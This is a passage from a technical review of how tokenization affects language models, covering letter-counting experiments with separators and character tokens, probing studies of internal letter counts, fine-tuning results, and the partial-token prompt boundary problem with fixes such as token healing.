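Separators change more than how the text is split into tokens, a problem Singh and Strouse addressed in their work on addition. Zhang and colleagues think quoted letters work better than spaced ones because a quoted letter does not share its token with a space.

With written steps and the longest strings, adding a comma after each letter in the space-separated format raised accuracy from 10.9% to 28.1% for the letter a, and from 18.6% to 42.3% for b. Separating the letters can't alone explain this gain, because both formats contain the same letter tokens. The extra tokens may let the model do more computation, or the commas may make it easier for the model to keep track of its place in the string.

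The quoted format could benefit from the same effects. It has more separators than the comma format, and in the paper's printed prompt the letters also stand in square brackets, like a Python list. GPT-4o mini went through the "first element", the "second element" and so on. A useful control would quote groups of letters, as in "abb", "ab", which adds separators but keeps the letters in each group together. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much of the rise from 2.0% to 56.1% comes from separating the letters rather than presenting them as a list. The undercounting and the misspelled example are good reasons to think that separation accounts for a large part.

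The best format also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, having it write out its steps each time. When counting the letter a in the longest strings, it was right 50.6% of the time with unbroken strings, 76.1% with spaces, 91.4% with commas and 87.3% with quoted letters. They suspect that quoted letters did slightly worse than commas because the quoted format led to longer chains of thought, in which the model lost track. Anthropic hasn't published this model's tokenizer, so outsiders can't check exactly how it splits each format. But Claude's result with unbroken strings, against 2.0% for GPT-4o mini, shows that a model can often recover the letters of a random string that has no separators.

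### Separate letters in an unchanged string

Zheng and colleagues supplied character-level tokens directly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without separators, so the text stayed the same. The test had 1,001 questions, each about a string of five to ten characters that has its own entry in Llama's vocabulary. The model had to count how many times the string's most common letter occurs, such as "r" in "strawberry". Accuracy rose from 66.5% with canonical tokens to 73.5% with one token per character.

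Llama's gain of 7 points is much smaller than GPT-4o mini's gain of 51 points on short strings with written steps, partly because Llama started from a higher level. The gap is still large when measured as the share of errors removed. Character-level tokens removed about a fifth of Llama's errors, while quoted letters removed 94% of GPT-4o mini's.

Written steps probably account for much of the rest. The sample question from Zheng and colleagues includes no instruction to keep a running count. If Llama mostly answered without a running count, its result is better compared with GPT-4o mini's results without steps, where accuracy rose from 30.1% to 50.7%. That rise removed just under 30% of the errors, which is not far from Llama's one fifth.

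The strings also differ. Every test item had appeared as a single token in Llama's training, often in contexts that give clues to its spelling, so Llama had less to gain from seeing the letters. Random strings of a's and b's provide no such clues. The items were also short, and the most common letter in a short word often occurs only two or three times, which makes a guess more likely to be right. For ordinary words, *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) found that word length and the true count mattered more than how the tokenizer split the word.

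Character-level tokens may also lose some of their benefit because Llama had hardly ever seen text in this form, whereas lists of quoted letters are common in code. Zheng and colleagues had it choose which of two words was misspelled, where the misspelled word was in its normal tokens and the correctly spelled one was in non-canonical tokens. It was right only 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it could repeat 92% of the re-tokenized words correctly. So the model could usually identify the words but tended to treat the unusual tokens as a spelling mistake, which is unhelpful for counting letters. Character-level tokens even made it worse at CUTE, a benchmark of spelling tasks.

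This experiment isolates the effect of tokenization more cleanly, and it shows that canonical tokens cause some of Llama's counting errors on short vocabulary items. It can't show how much they matter for long random strings. Researchers could test that by giving one model the same random strings in three forms: unbroken, as character-level tokens without separators, and as quoted letters. The difference in accuracy between the last two would measure the effect of the separators.

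### Differences between letters

In the longest quoted strings with written steps, GPT-4o mini counted the letter a correctly 56.1% of the time and b 70.8%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with strings of e's and z's, and the model was right 70.7% of the time for e and 74.8% for z. In both pairs, it was more accurate with the letter that is rarer in English.

They followed this up with strings of 80 to 100 letters, made from z, b, r and e. With quoted letters, accuracy again fell as the letters became more common:

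| Letter | Share of letters in English text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0.07% | 61.6% |
| b | 1.48% | 60.2% |
| r | 6.02% | 54.1% |
| e | 12.70% | 51.9% |

The tokenizer splits all these strings into one token per letter, so the split can't explain the differences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a common letter's token gains more associations in training and that these interfere when the model identifies matching letters. The token for "a", for example, is also used for the English article.

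This is a guess, and frequency alone doesn't explain all the results. The letter e is more common than a, yet the model counted e's much better in the two-letter strings. Those strings also paired e and a with different letters, which may have affected the counts. The differences still show that what the model has learned about individual tokens can affect counting even when the tokens are separated.

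### Later experiments

*Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, the 2025 paper with the mistaken claim about parity, is by the original study's three authors and two others. It reprints the GPT-4o mini counting figures, so it isn't an independent replication. It also compares strings with lists on two other tasks, sorting and reversing. With prescribed steps, GPT-4o mini correctly reversed 50.2% of random strings of five to ten letters, and 72.1% when the letters came as a list. For 25 to 30 letters, the figures were 12.6% and 23.8%.

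Lists helped much less with sorting letters alphabetically. Accuracy rose from 28.0% to 35.1% for five to ten letters, and from 2.4% to 3.4% for 15 to 20. To reverse a string, the model needs only the letters and their positions. Sorting also requires it to compare the letters and keep track of which ones it has used, and separating the letters only gives it access to them.

In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models on a related task, counting all the characters in a string. They compared English words with random strings of the same lengths, without inserting separators. Tokenizers split the random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token, compared with 3.2 for the English words.

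Across six tasks, including this one, Larni and colleagues made 197 comparisons between English and random text. The difference was statistically significant in 25, and in 23 of those the models did better on the random text. We would not expect unfamiliar strings to be easier than real words unless their form helped, and Larni and colleagues attribute the advantage to the smaller tokens. But most comparisons showed no significant difference, so the effect is far from general.

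They also report that, without extended reasoning, the models' accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. This is weaker evidence about tokens because words with more tokens are usually longer. Random strings did better than English words with the same number of tokens, but they were probably also shorter, since each of their tokens holds fewer characters.

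The results do suggest that the limit on counting in one pass has risen. Larni and colleagues ran Qwen3.5, a family of open models, without extended reasoning. After four solved examples, the version with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable values in the network) gave the correct length for 69.8% of strings, the one with 9 billion for 88.0% and the one with 27 billion for 95.8%. The strings were only as long as English words, and finding a string's length is simpler than picking out one letter. But models of the same design improved steadily with size, so a small 2024 model's failure to count without written steps doesn't establish a limit for transformers in general.

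## Counting letters in ordinary words

In 2024, most language models answered "2" when users asked how many r's are in "strawberry", which has three. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) both give the usual explanation, that the model receives only numbers standing for tokens and so can't reason about the letters.

Taken literally, this explanation can't be right. The *Primer* also describes a workaround in which the user first asks for a list of the letters in "strawberry" and then asks how many r's the list contains. With this workaround, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered correctly. They received the word in its usual tokens and wrote out the spelling themselves, so they must have learned it in training.

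A weaker version of the explanation is still plausible, in which tokens make spelling harder to learn, or harder to use when the model has to answer at once. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists 16 ways of writing "strawberry", with different capitals, spaces and punctuation, for which GPT-4's tokenizer uses 22 different tokens. The model has to learn to connect all of these with the same spelling.

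Models count letters better when there are separators between the letters, but the separators may also help in ways unrelated to tokenization. Studies that use ordinary words with their usual tokenization avoid this problem.

### Errors with repeated letters

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, tested eight models on 10,000 random words. The models had to count how many times each letter appeared in a word, and one wrong count made the whole answer wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters failed on 63% to 74%. The prompt included "strawberry" as a solved example, with three r's. As printed in the paper, the example leaves out the letter t, which may have encouraged the models to omit letters too.

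The models made far more mistakes with letters that occur more than once in a word, usually counting too few. They seldom listed letters that weren't in the word. Fu and colleagues conclude that models can recognise letters but have trouble counting them. This would also explain why the models made more errors with common letters such as e than with rare ones, since common letters are more likely to repeat.

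To check the role of tokens, they looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. The error rate was similar whether both copies were in one token or in two. They also calculated how strongly errors correlate with properties of the word, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Uzan and Pinter did the same for CharBench, their benchmark of questions about strings of 4 to 10 characters. The table gives their figures for counting one letter, with the signs reversed so that positive numbers mean more errors in both columns.

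| Property of the word | Fu and colleagues, range across eight models | Uzan and Pinter, average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Number of letters minus number of distinct letters | 0.45 to 0.72 | not measured |
| True count of the letter | not measured | 0.31 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Average characters per token | not measured | 0.14 |
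| Frequency of the word | −0.05 to 0.02 | not measured |

Fu and colleagues infer that tokenization plays no fundamental role, but their evidence doesn't establish this because nearly every letter they tested was inside a longer token. They compared two ways of grouping a pair of letters into longer tokens and had no condition in which the letters were separate tokens. As they note, a model may have learned that "berry" contains an r without learning that it contains two. This would produce the same pattern of low counts for repeated letters.

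Token count is also an ambiguous measure. Longer words tend to have more tokens, so errors should rise with token count. But among words of the same length, those split into more tokens have shorter tokens, which should make the letters easier to identify. The two effects could partly cancel, leaving a weak correlation between token count and errors even if tokenization affects letter counting.

Tokens have a clearer connection with errors when a model must find a letter's position. CharBench also asks for the position of a letter's first or last occurrence in a word. For GPT-4o, the best model tested, the length of the token containing the letter correlated most strongly with errors on these questions, at about 0.25. For the weaker models, other properties, such as how far into the word the letter was, often had a stronger correlation with errors.

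The seven models were also much worse at locating letters than at counting them. They averaged 77.3% on counting a letter, 43.6% on finding its first occurrence and 32.4% on finding its last. This may be because a model can learn which letters a token contains without learning their exact order, which would be enough for many counting questions but not for questions about position.

### Testing three popular explanations

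Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, used 500 English words to test three explanations for counting errors: tokenization, a lack of training on individual characters, and too many different letters in a word. They asked models how often a letter occurs in a word, whether the word contains a given string, how long it is, and how many distinct letters it has. GPT-4o answered the first question correctly 82.4% of the time, while the eight open models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%.

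To test whether tokenization explains errors in counting letters, Xu and Ma inserted dashes, spaces or commas between the letters and altered the words in ten other ways, such as shuffling or replacing letters. They also supplied each character as a separate token without changing the text. Neither method consistently improved performance, and they rejected tokenization as the explanation.

The direct character tokens are the cleaner of the two tests, but Xu and Ma's conclusion is still too strong. They decided that unchanged or lower accuracy would refute the tokenization explanation. But the unfamiliar form may cancel the benefit of separate letters, and a model that can't keep count would fail with either tokenization. Character tokens did help Llama 3.1 in Zheng and colleagues' test, so the result isn't the same for every model and set of words.

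Xu and Ma tested whether models lack training on characters by having them judge the sentiment of film reviews and the emotion in Twitter messages written as separate characters. Accuracy was only slightly lower than on normal text. This shows that the models could read words spelled out in characters, but a model can judge a review correctly even if it misreads some words, and it doesn't need to know exactly how many times any letter appears.

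The third explanation comes from theoretical work on how many different items a transformer can count. Xu and Ma varied the number of distinct letters while holding word length fixed, then did the reverse. The number of distinct letters had no clear effect on GPT-4o or Llama 3, but both became less accurate as words grew longer than ten letters.

Written reasoning helped far more than changing the tokens. With it, GPT-4o came close to 100% on all four questions with the words still in their usual tokens. GPT-4o mini often failed on unbroken random strings even with written steps, but it is a different model and had no learned spellings for those strings. GPT-4o's main difficulty with ordinary words seems to have been using its knowledge of their spelling before answering.

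### Looking for the count inside the model

A model might give the wrong count even when its internal activity contains the right one. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) claim in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that this happens often. They studied 12 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Half were base models, trained only to continue text, and half were instruction-tuned versions, trained further to answer requests.

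The models completed 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is ", and the most probable next token counted as the answer, so they couldn't write any steps. The correct answers were evenly divided among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Most of the instruction-tuned models alternated between 1 and 2 and reached about 40%.

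To look for the count inside the models, Datta and colleagues trained linear probes. At each layer, a transformer represents a token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small separate classifier that tries to predict something from these numbers. It multiplies the hidden state **h** by a table of learned weights *W* to get a score for each possible count:

**z** = *W***h**

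The count with the highest score is the probe's prediction. The researchers trained separate probes for each letter and layer on words with known counts, and tested them on words that weren't in the training set. They read the hidden state at three positions, with these results for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

| Position of the hidden state | What the probe predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
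| A single token | The letter's count in that token | Above 90% in the early layers |
| The last token of the word | The letter's count in the word | Reliably above 80% |
| The last token of the prompt | The letter's count in the word | Below 80% |

The model computes its answer at the last position. Datta and colleagues conclude that the count is present in the word's hidden state and that some of this information is lost before the model produces its answer.

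They next examined how the answer develops from layer to layer. A method called the logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier hidden state, which gives provisional probabilities for the next token. The researchers measured the gap between the answer the model eventually gave and the correct one:

Δ*p* = *P*(given answer) − *P*(correct answer)

Datta and colleagues averaged this gap over about 100 prompts that the model had answered incorrectly. The gap grew sharply near the end of the network. In Qwen, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer widened it by about 4 percentage points, and the attention and feed-forward parts of the last layer added about 9 and 8 points. In Llama, nearly all of the increase came from the last layer's feed-forward part, which added about 7.5 points. They say these components suppress the correct answer.

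### Whether the model suppresses a correct count

The logit-lens result is weak evidence of suppression. When a model answers wrongly, the wrong answer must end with a higher probability than the correct one. Both probabilities are usually close to zero in the early layers, so the gap has to open in a later layer. The gap can also widen while the correct answer becomes more likely. If the probability of "1" rises from 30% to 60% and that of the correct "2" rises from 20% to 25%, the gap grows from 10 to 35 points without any suppression of "2".

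Qwen tends to answer 1, so a simpler explanation may be that its last layers raise the probability of "1" whatever the word is. This would help when the correct answer is 1 and hurt otherwise. Comparing correct and incorrect answers would help to test this, but the average covers only incorrect ones.

Datta and colleagues provide more direct evidence using activation patching, the method of copying internal activity between prompts that Sandoval applied to 9.8 and 9.11. They used pairs such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of a's in ada is". They found no attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, that specialised in carrying letter counts. But copying the activity of one late head in Qwen from the prompt with the correct answer consistently made that answer less likely. So at least one component can work against the correct count, although this doesn't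 show that it causes most of the errors.

A probe can show that a classifier can recover a count from the hidden state, but not that the model uses that count or has done the counting. The hidden state might contain separate clues about the letters in different parts of the word, and the probe could learn to add them up itself.

A probe may also succeed without using letter counts. Words with three r's are usually longer than words with one, so a probe could use length to help guess the count. Controls for such shortcuts include training the same probe on random labels and comparing the probe with a classifier given only simple facts about the word. Datta and colleagues didn't train a probe on random labels, arguing that a probe can't memorise the answers when it trains and tests on different words. Using different words doesn't rule out shortcuts such as length. Different words can also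 share tokens, so a probe could learn from "blueberry" that a word ending in "berry" has at least two r's and apply this to "strawberry".

The results from single-token probes are harder to dismiss, since the probes were tested on tokens absent from their training set. Near-duplicate tokens might still improve the probes' scores. Rabe and colleagues count 11 entries for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, with different capitals and spacing. If tokens from a similar vocabulary are split so that "Apple" is in the training set and "apple" is in the test set, the probe may only need to detect that the two are related.

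In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) studied 16 open models using a stricter baseline for each probe, namely predictors that had only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. In every model, the probes were better than these predictors at identifying a word's first, last and most frequent letter. About 70% of this advantage was already present in the token's initial row of values, before the network had processed the sentence. This is strong evidence that models learn a good deal about spelling from ordinary tokens.

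Counting was harder to assess. Acharya and colleagues could measure count information beyond the simple predictors only after choosing words so that length, repeated letters and the letter being counted gave no clue to the answer. Datta and colleagues balanced the counts but didn't remove these shortcuts, so their figures of 80% and 90% probably overstate how much count information the hidden states contain.

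The two studies also suggest different things about model size. Datta and colleagues saw no improvement between their smaller and larger models. Acharya and colleagues read the hidden state at the position where the model must answer, and found that asking a question about a word added more information there in larger models. In Qwen3-0.6B, a probe identified the last letter less accurately from the answer position than from the word itself, while in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it was more accurate from the answer position. Acharya and colleagues didn't test whether this gain also grows with model size for letter counts, but their result is a reason to doubt that larger models lose spelling information in the same way.

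These models probably had more information about letters than their answers showed, but the evidence doesn't establish that they usually computed the correct count and then suppressed it.

A similar mismatch can occur when no letters are hidden. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on counting the items in lists of common words, such as "beach door window letter bird", where each word is one token. A probe recovered the correct length for 75% of the 12-word lists and at least 85% of the lists at every other length. The model's own accuracy was 25% or lower at the odd lengths. The probe may have relied on how far into the prompt the list ended, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the model had counted the items. But hidden letters can't explain the model's errors, because the task was to count whole words.

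### How much the prompts contributed

The near-chance accuracy in Datta and colleagues' study partly reflects how they asked the question. In Zheng and colleagues' counting test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right about two thirds of the time with its usual tokens. That test used different words and a different range of answers, but a model that could only guess wouldn't do so well. Datta and colleagues included no solved examples in their prompts, and Acharya and colleagues found that without them, larger models often continue a sentence of this kind instead of answering it.

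Their prompts also end in a space, which can distort a prediction when the space would normally be part of the next token. This probably matters little for answers in digits. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 split text by rules similar to GPT-4o's, which keep a space separate from the number after it. Gemma 2 uses another type of tokenizer, but it also splits off digits, and the space should remain separate there too. In all three, a final space followed by "2" should match the usual tokens. The space could still make a model less likely to write the number as a word, because the token " two" normally includes the leading space. Datta and colleagues didn't compare prompts with and without the space.

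Accuracy also fell as words split into more tokens. A model that always answered 1 would produce the same trend, so the trend doesn't by itself show that tokenization causes the errors. Words with more tokens are usually longer and more likely to contain a letter two or three times, so "1" is wrong more often. Always answering 1 can also explain why the models did badly with letters that appear at both the start and the end of a word, since such letters occur at least twice.

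### Improving the count without changing the tokens

If ordinary tokens made letter counting impossible, further training with the same tokens wouldn't help. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. They trained separate versions to count r, a or m in several thousand words, then tested each on 7,790 other words. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers:

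| Model | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

Training on one letter nearly eliminated the errors for that letter. Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains and how to add them up. It must also have learned something more general, because training on r removed most errors for m. But training on r hardly helped with a, and the paper doesn't explain why.

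Xu and Ma had less success with Llama 3. Training it to count a letter, using examples with written reasoning, raised its accuracy on that task from 34.6% to 70.4% but did not make it better at spelling tasks in general. Its accuracy fell from 74.6% to 64.4% on word length and from 57.8% to 35.0% on the number of distinct letters.

Rabe and colleagues instead built spelling information into a model from the start. Their spelling bee embeddings average each token's usual vector with a second vector computed from the token's first 16 bytes, so the network receives the letters along with the token. The tokenizer and the number of tokens stay the same. The team trained two models of about 800 million parameters on the same data, one with this change and one without.

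The change raised accuracy at counting a letter from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither model could reverse a word. The results are good evidence that missing spelling information causes some counting errors, and the comparison avoids both separators and unfamiliar tokens. But the improved model still got nearly three quarters of the counting questions wrong, so having the letters available was far from enough for a model of this size.

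### Strawberries in newer models

OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model trained to reason before answering, correctly counted three r's in "strawberry", which took it around 22 seconds according to the *Primer*. By November 2025, the leading models usually answered the question correctly when asked directly, but Rabe and colleagues still got wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini by changing the question slightly. Gemini failed when they added an extra r to "strawberry" and a confusing parenthesis to the question. They also found errors with other misspelled words and an invented one.

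They picked these examples by hand after a few attempts, so the examples don't show how often the models fail, and later models may do better. But the examples do show why a correct answer about "strawberry" is no longer good evidence that a model can count letters. Rabe and colleagues print further answers from January 2026 as evidence that developers deliberately trained recent models on this question. The models could also have learned the answer from web pages, since many included both the question and its answer by then.

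What a model has learned about a word can also interfere with counting its letters, even when the model spells the word out correctly. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) prints a model's written reasoning, which finds r's at positions 3, 8 and 9 in "strawberry" but then casts doubt on the total because the model had learned that the word has two. In *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), a model counting the r's in "strawberrry" lists the letters and correctly finds four, but when it checks its work it goes back to the normal spelling and starts to cast doubt on the count. In both cases the model had already written the letters out one by one, so the doubt came from what it had learned about the word.

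## Prompts that end in a space or in the middle of a token

Researchers change tokenization deliberately when they regroup the digits of a number or separate the letters of a word. A prompt can also change it by accident, because the tokenizer has to end its last token where the prompt ends. If a single token would normally cover the end of the prompt and the start of the continuation, the prompt contains only part of that token's text, and the model often continues badly. Researchers call this the partial token problem or the prompt boundary problem.

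Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, define it by comparing two ways to encode the same text. One is to encode the prompt and the continuation separately and join the results. The other is to encode them together as one text. The problem can arise when the two token sequences differ:

encode(prompt) + encode(continuation) ≠ encode(prompt + continuation)

The sequence on the right is canonical, but the token boundary at the end of the prompt makes the one on the left non-canonical. A prompt has the problem if the model gives the two sequences different probabilities.

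### Why the model avoids the missing letter

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt " natural language processin" and the continuation "g". A small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave the two token sequences these probabilities:

| Encoding | Tokens for the last word | Probability of the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and continuation together | " processing" | 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Prompt and continuation separately | " process" · "in" · "g" | 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

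The second probability is about 30 million times smaller, although the text is identical. Most of the difference comes before the g. After " natural language", the model gives the token " processing" a probability of 0.788 but gives " process" followed by "in" only 1.35 × 10⁻⁵, about 58,000 times less. The letter g then gets a probability of 0.002, when it should be close to 1, which accounts for the remaining factor of about 500. Only this last step affects the user, because the prompt has already fixed the earlier tokens.

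The model gives g a low probability because of how its training text was tokenized. The tokenizer always encodes " processing" as one token, so the model never saw " process" and "in" followed by "g" in training. It therefore learned to treat those two tokens as strong evidence against a g. This is correct for its training data but wrong for a typed prompt, where the token boundary shows only where the user stopped typing.

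### A space at the end of the prompt

In English, the most common cause is a space after the last word. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-2 with "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gave the token " one" a probability of 0.98 and completed the proverb with "one-eyed man is king". When they added a space at the end, the probability of "one" fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and GPT-2 continued with "ills of the world are seen".

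In GPT-2's vocabulary, the space before a word is normally part of the word's token. A lone space at the end of a prompt therefore suggests that no ordinary word comes next, just as the token " process" followed by "in" suggests that the next letter is not "g".

Vieira and colleagues turn this into a general test. They take two possible continuations that begin with the same characters and move those characters into the prompt. If the model handled text consistently, the ratio between the two continuations' probabilities would stay the same. GPT-2 fails this test. It found " one" far more probable than " ills", but moving the space into the prompt made "ills" more probable than "one".

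The problem doesn't occur when the tokenizer would keep the space separate anyway, as those of GPT-4o and Llama 3 do before a digit.

Programming code has several other kinds of partial token, which Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion*, describe:

- **Part of a word.** A programmer types "re" and wants the model to complete it to "return". The model instead treats "re" as the name of a variable and writes "re = []".
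- **Punctuation.** Many vocabularies have a single token for a closing bracket followed by a colon. A prompt that ends after the bracket makes the colon less likely.
- **Indentation.** Python marks the structure of a program by indenting lines, and tokenizers often encode a run of spaces as one token. If a line needs eight spaces and the prompt ends after four, the model tends not to add the other four, because in training it saw all eight as a single token.

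### How often words end inside a token

An English prompt usually avoids the problem if it ends with a complete word and no space, because pretokenization normally stops a token from running on into the next word. The recent tokenizers that allow tokens such as " of the" could cause the problem even in these prompts. Punctuation can cause it even with GPT-2, which encodes the full stop and closing quotation mark at the end of the proverb as one token, so a prompt that stopped after the full stop would split that token.

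Chinese has no spaces between words, and German joins words into long compounds. Xu and colleagues measured how often a word boundary in these languages falls inside a token, using 1,000 Wikipedia entries in each language and automatic tools to find the words. For code, they measured how often the end of a punctuation mark falls inside a token. The table gives the percentages for seven tokenizers:

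| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 63.6 |
| Hunyuan | 24.9 | 37.2 | 66.3 |
| Llama 3 | 24.5 | 37.8 | 68.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 68.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 18.1 | 5.5 | 65.7 |
| Gemma | 14.1 | 3.4 | 25.1 |

A vocabulary with more Chinese tokens doesn't necessarily do better. Hunyuan, a Chinese model family from Tencent, has 45,131 of them and Llama 3 has 4,301, yet their rates are nearly the same. The German figures vary widely, and the paper doesn't explain why Hunyuan and Llama 3 are so far above the others. The automatic tools also misidentify some word endings, so the Chinese and German rates are approximate.

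### Repeating a sentence from the middle

To measure the effect on a model's output, Xu and colleagues needed prompts with only one correct continuation. They gave the model a complete sentence, asked it to repeat the sentence, and supplied the beginning of the repetition, so the model only had to copy the rest. The supplied text always ended at a word boundary, or after a punctuation mark in code, but in the middle of a token that the model would normally use.

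For comparison, they shortened each prompt to end where a canonical token ends, which they call a token-aligned prompt. One of the Chinese sentences contains 它是一个群岛 ("it is an archipelago"), in which 是一个 ("is a") is a single token. When the prompt ended after 是 ("is"), Qwen3-32B skipped the next two characters and wrote 群岛 ("archipelago"). When the prompt ended one character earlier, the model copied everything correctly.

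Here are the percentages of correct continuations for some of the models:

| Model | Text | Token-aligned prompt | Prompt ending inside a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Chinese | 93.9 | 15.4 |
| Hunyuan 4B | Chinese | 94.0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | German | 89.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 88.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Code | 88.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 99.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Code | 99.6 | 4.0 |

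The token-aligned prompt changes the text as well as the tokens, so it isn't a perfect control. But it gives the model less of the answer, which should make the task slightly harder, so the large improvement must come from the position of the boundary. A lack of knowledge can't explain the failures either, because the full sentence was in the prompt.

The kinds of errors also fit this explanation. After 它经常出现 ("it often appears"), the correct next character was 在 ("in"), which Qwen's tokenizer joins to the verb. The model wrote 于 instead, which also means "in" here. The boundary seems to have made 在 improbable without changing the meaning the model predicted. In German, the model completed "Stein" ("stone") to "Steinplatten" ("stone slabs") instead of "Steinstufen" ("stone steps"). In code, models often added a space or skipped a character.

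Xu and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct next token after each kind of prompt. For Qwen3-32B in Chinese, the average log-probability was 7.49 lower when the prompt ended inside a token. If these are natural logarithms, the correct token became about 1,800 times less probable (e^7.49). For Gemma in code, the difference was 2.26, or a factor of about ten, but accuracy fell from 99.6% to 4.0%. The model always chose the most probable token, so a tenfold drop could be enough to make it choose a wrong one.

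Copying a sentence is an artificial task, so Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with translation and with writing programs from a description. Accuracy was lower even with token-aligned prompts, because these tasks have more than one good answer. Qwen3-32B matched the reference translation into Chinese in 51.0% of cases with token-aligned prompts and 16.0% with prompts that ended inside a token. In the programming task, the figures were 71.0% and 5.2%.

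These figures apply only to prompts that Xu and colleagues chose because they end in the middle of a token. Most Chinese words end at a token boundary, so most prompts that end with a complete word would not have this problem. If 20% of word boundaries fall inside one of Qwen's tokens and the model fails at about 85% of those, a prompt that stopped at a random word boundary would fail for this reason about 17% of the time. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different texts.

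### Why larger models don't do better

Xu and colleagues tested models of several sizes within the same families. The larger models lost at least as much accuracy as the smaller ones. This is unusual, because larger models generally cope better with awkward input. Singh and Strouse, for example, suspected that larger models were better at compensating for badly grouped digits.

They suggest that larger models have learned more exactly how the tokenizer splits text. A larger model would then be more certain that g can't follow " process" and "in", because that sequence never occurred in training. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. A test could train models of several sizes on text with some tokens randomly split. If the hypothesis is right, these models should no longer treat the token boundary as strong evidence about what comes next, and the larger ones should have no special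 disadvantage.

During training, the developers of DeepSeek-V3 similarly randomly split some tokens that contain several punctuation marks, to reduce the partial token problem. They didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the splits, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Random splitting also increases the number of tokens in a text and can spread the text's probability over many tokenizations.

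### Cutting back the prompt

A token-aligned prompt helps test whether the boundary caused an error. Athiwaratkun and colleagues used the same control in an earlier study of code completion. They cut off correct programs partway through a word and asked models to complete them. In the control, they removed the unfinished word. They also tested a repair they call token alignment, which removes the last tokens but makes the model's output begin with the removed text.

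The table shows the percentage of Python programs that passed their tests. StarCoder is a model trained on code, and LLaMA 7B is one of Meta's first open models.

| Prompt | StarCoder | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ends inside a word | 30.25 | 13.48 |
| Cut back to the last full word | 53.40 | 25.82 |
| Ends inside a word, with token alignment | 56.58 | 27.47 |

Removing two or three correct letters from the prompt nearly doubled the models' success. With token alignment, they could use those letters without the harmful token boundary, and they did slightly better still. In JavaScript, StarCoder did slightly worse with token alignment than with the shortened prompt, but far better with either than with the original prompt.

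The control prompts also need to be checked with token alignment, which should make little difference if they already end at a token boundary. In StarCoder's Python results, it raised accuracy on the shortened prompts by less than one point. But on SQuAD, a set of questions about short texts, it raised LLaMA's share of exactly correct answers to the original prompts from 6.04% to 14.65%. Those prompts may therefore also have ended in a partial token, perhaps a space. Without this check, a researcher would have underestimated how well the model could answer.

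### Token healing

Token healing is a simpler version of this repair. Scott Lundberg and Marco Tulio Ribeiro introduced it in 2023 for Guidance, a program for controlling the output of language models. It has four steps:

1. Encode the prompt.
2. Remove the last token.
3. Let the model choose a new token, but only from those that begin with the removed text.
4. Continue as usual.

When the proverb ends in a space, the last token is that space. Once it is removed, the model can generate any token that begins with a space. It generates " one" and completes the proverb correctly.

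Removing one token isn't always enough. Vieira and colleagues give the example "Hello, worl", which GPT-2 encodes as "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l" and requires the next token to begin with "l". But " wor" is still in the prompt, so the model can't use " world". The most probable choice is "l" again, and the model writes "Hello, worlwide". The method would have to remove " wor" as well. Guidance's *Token healing* says that the program can back up by more than one token, but in general the right number isn't known in advance.

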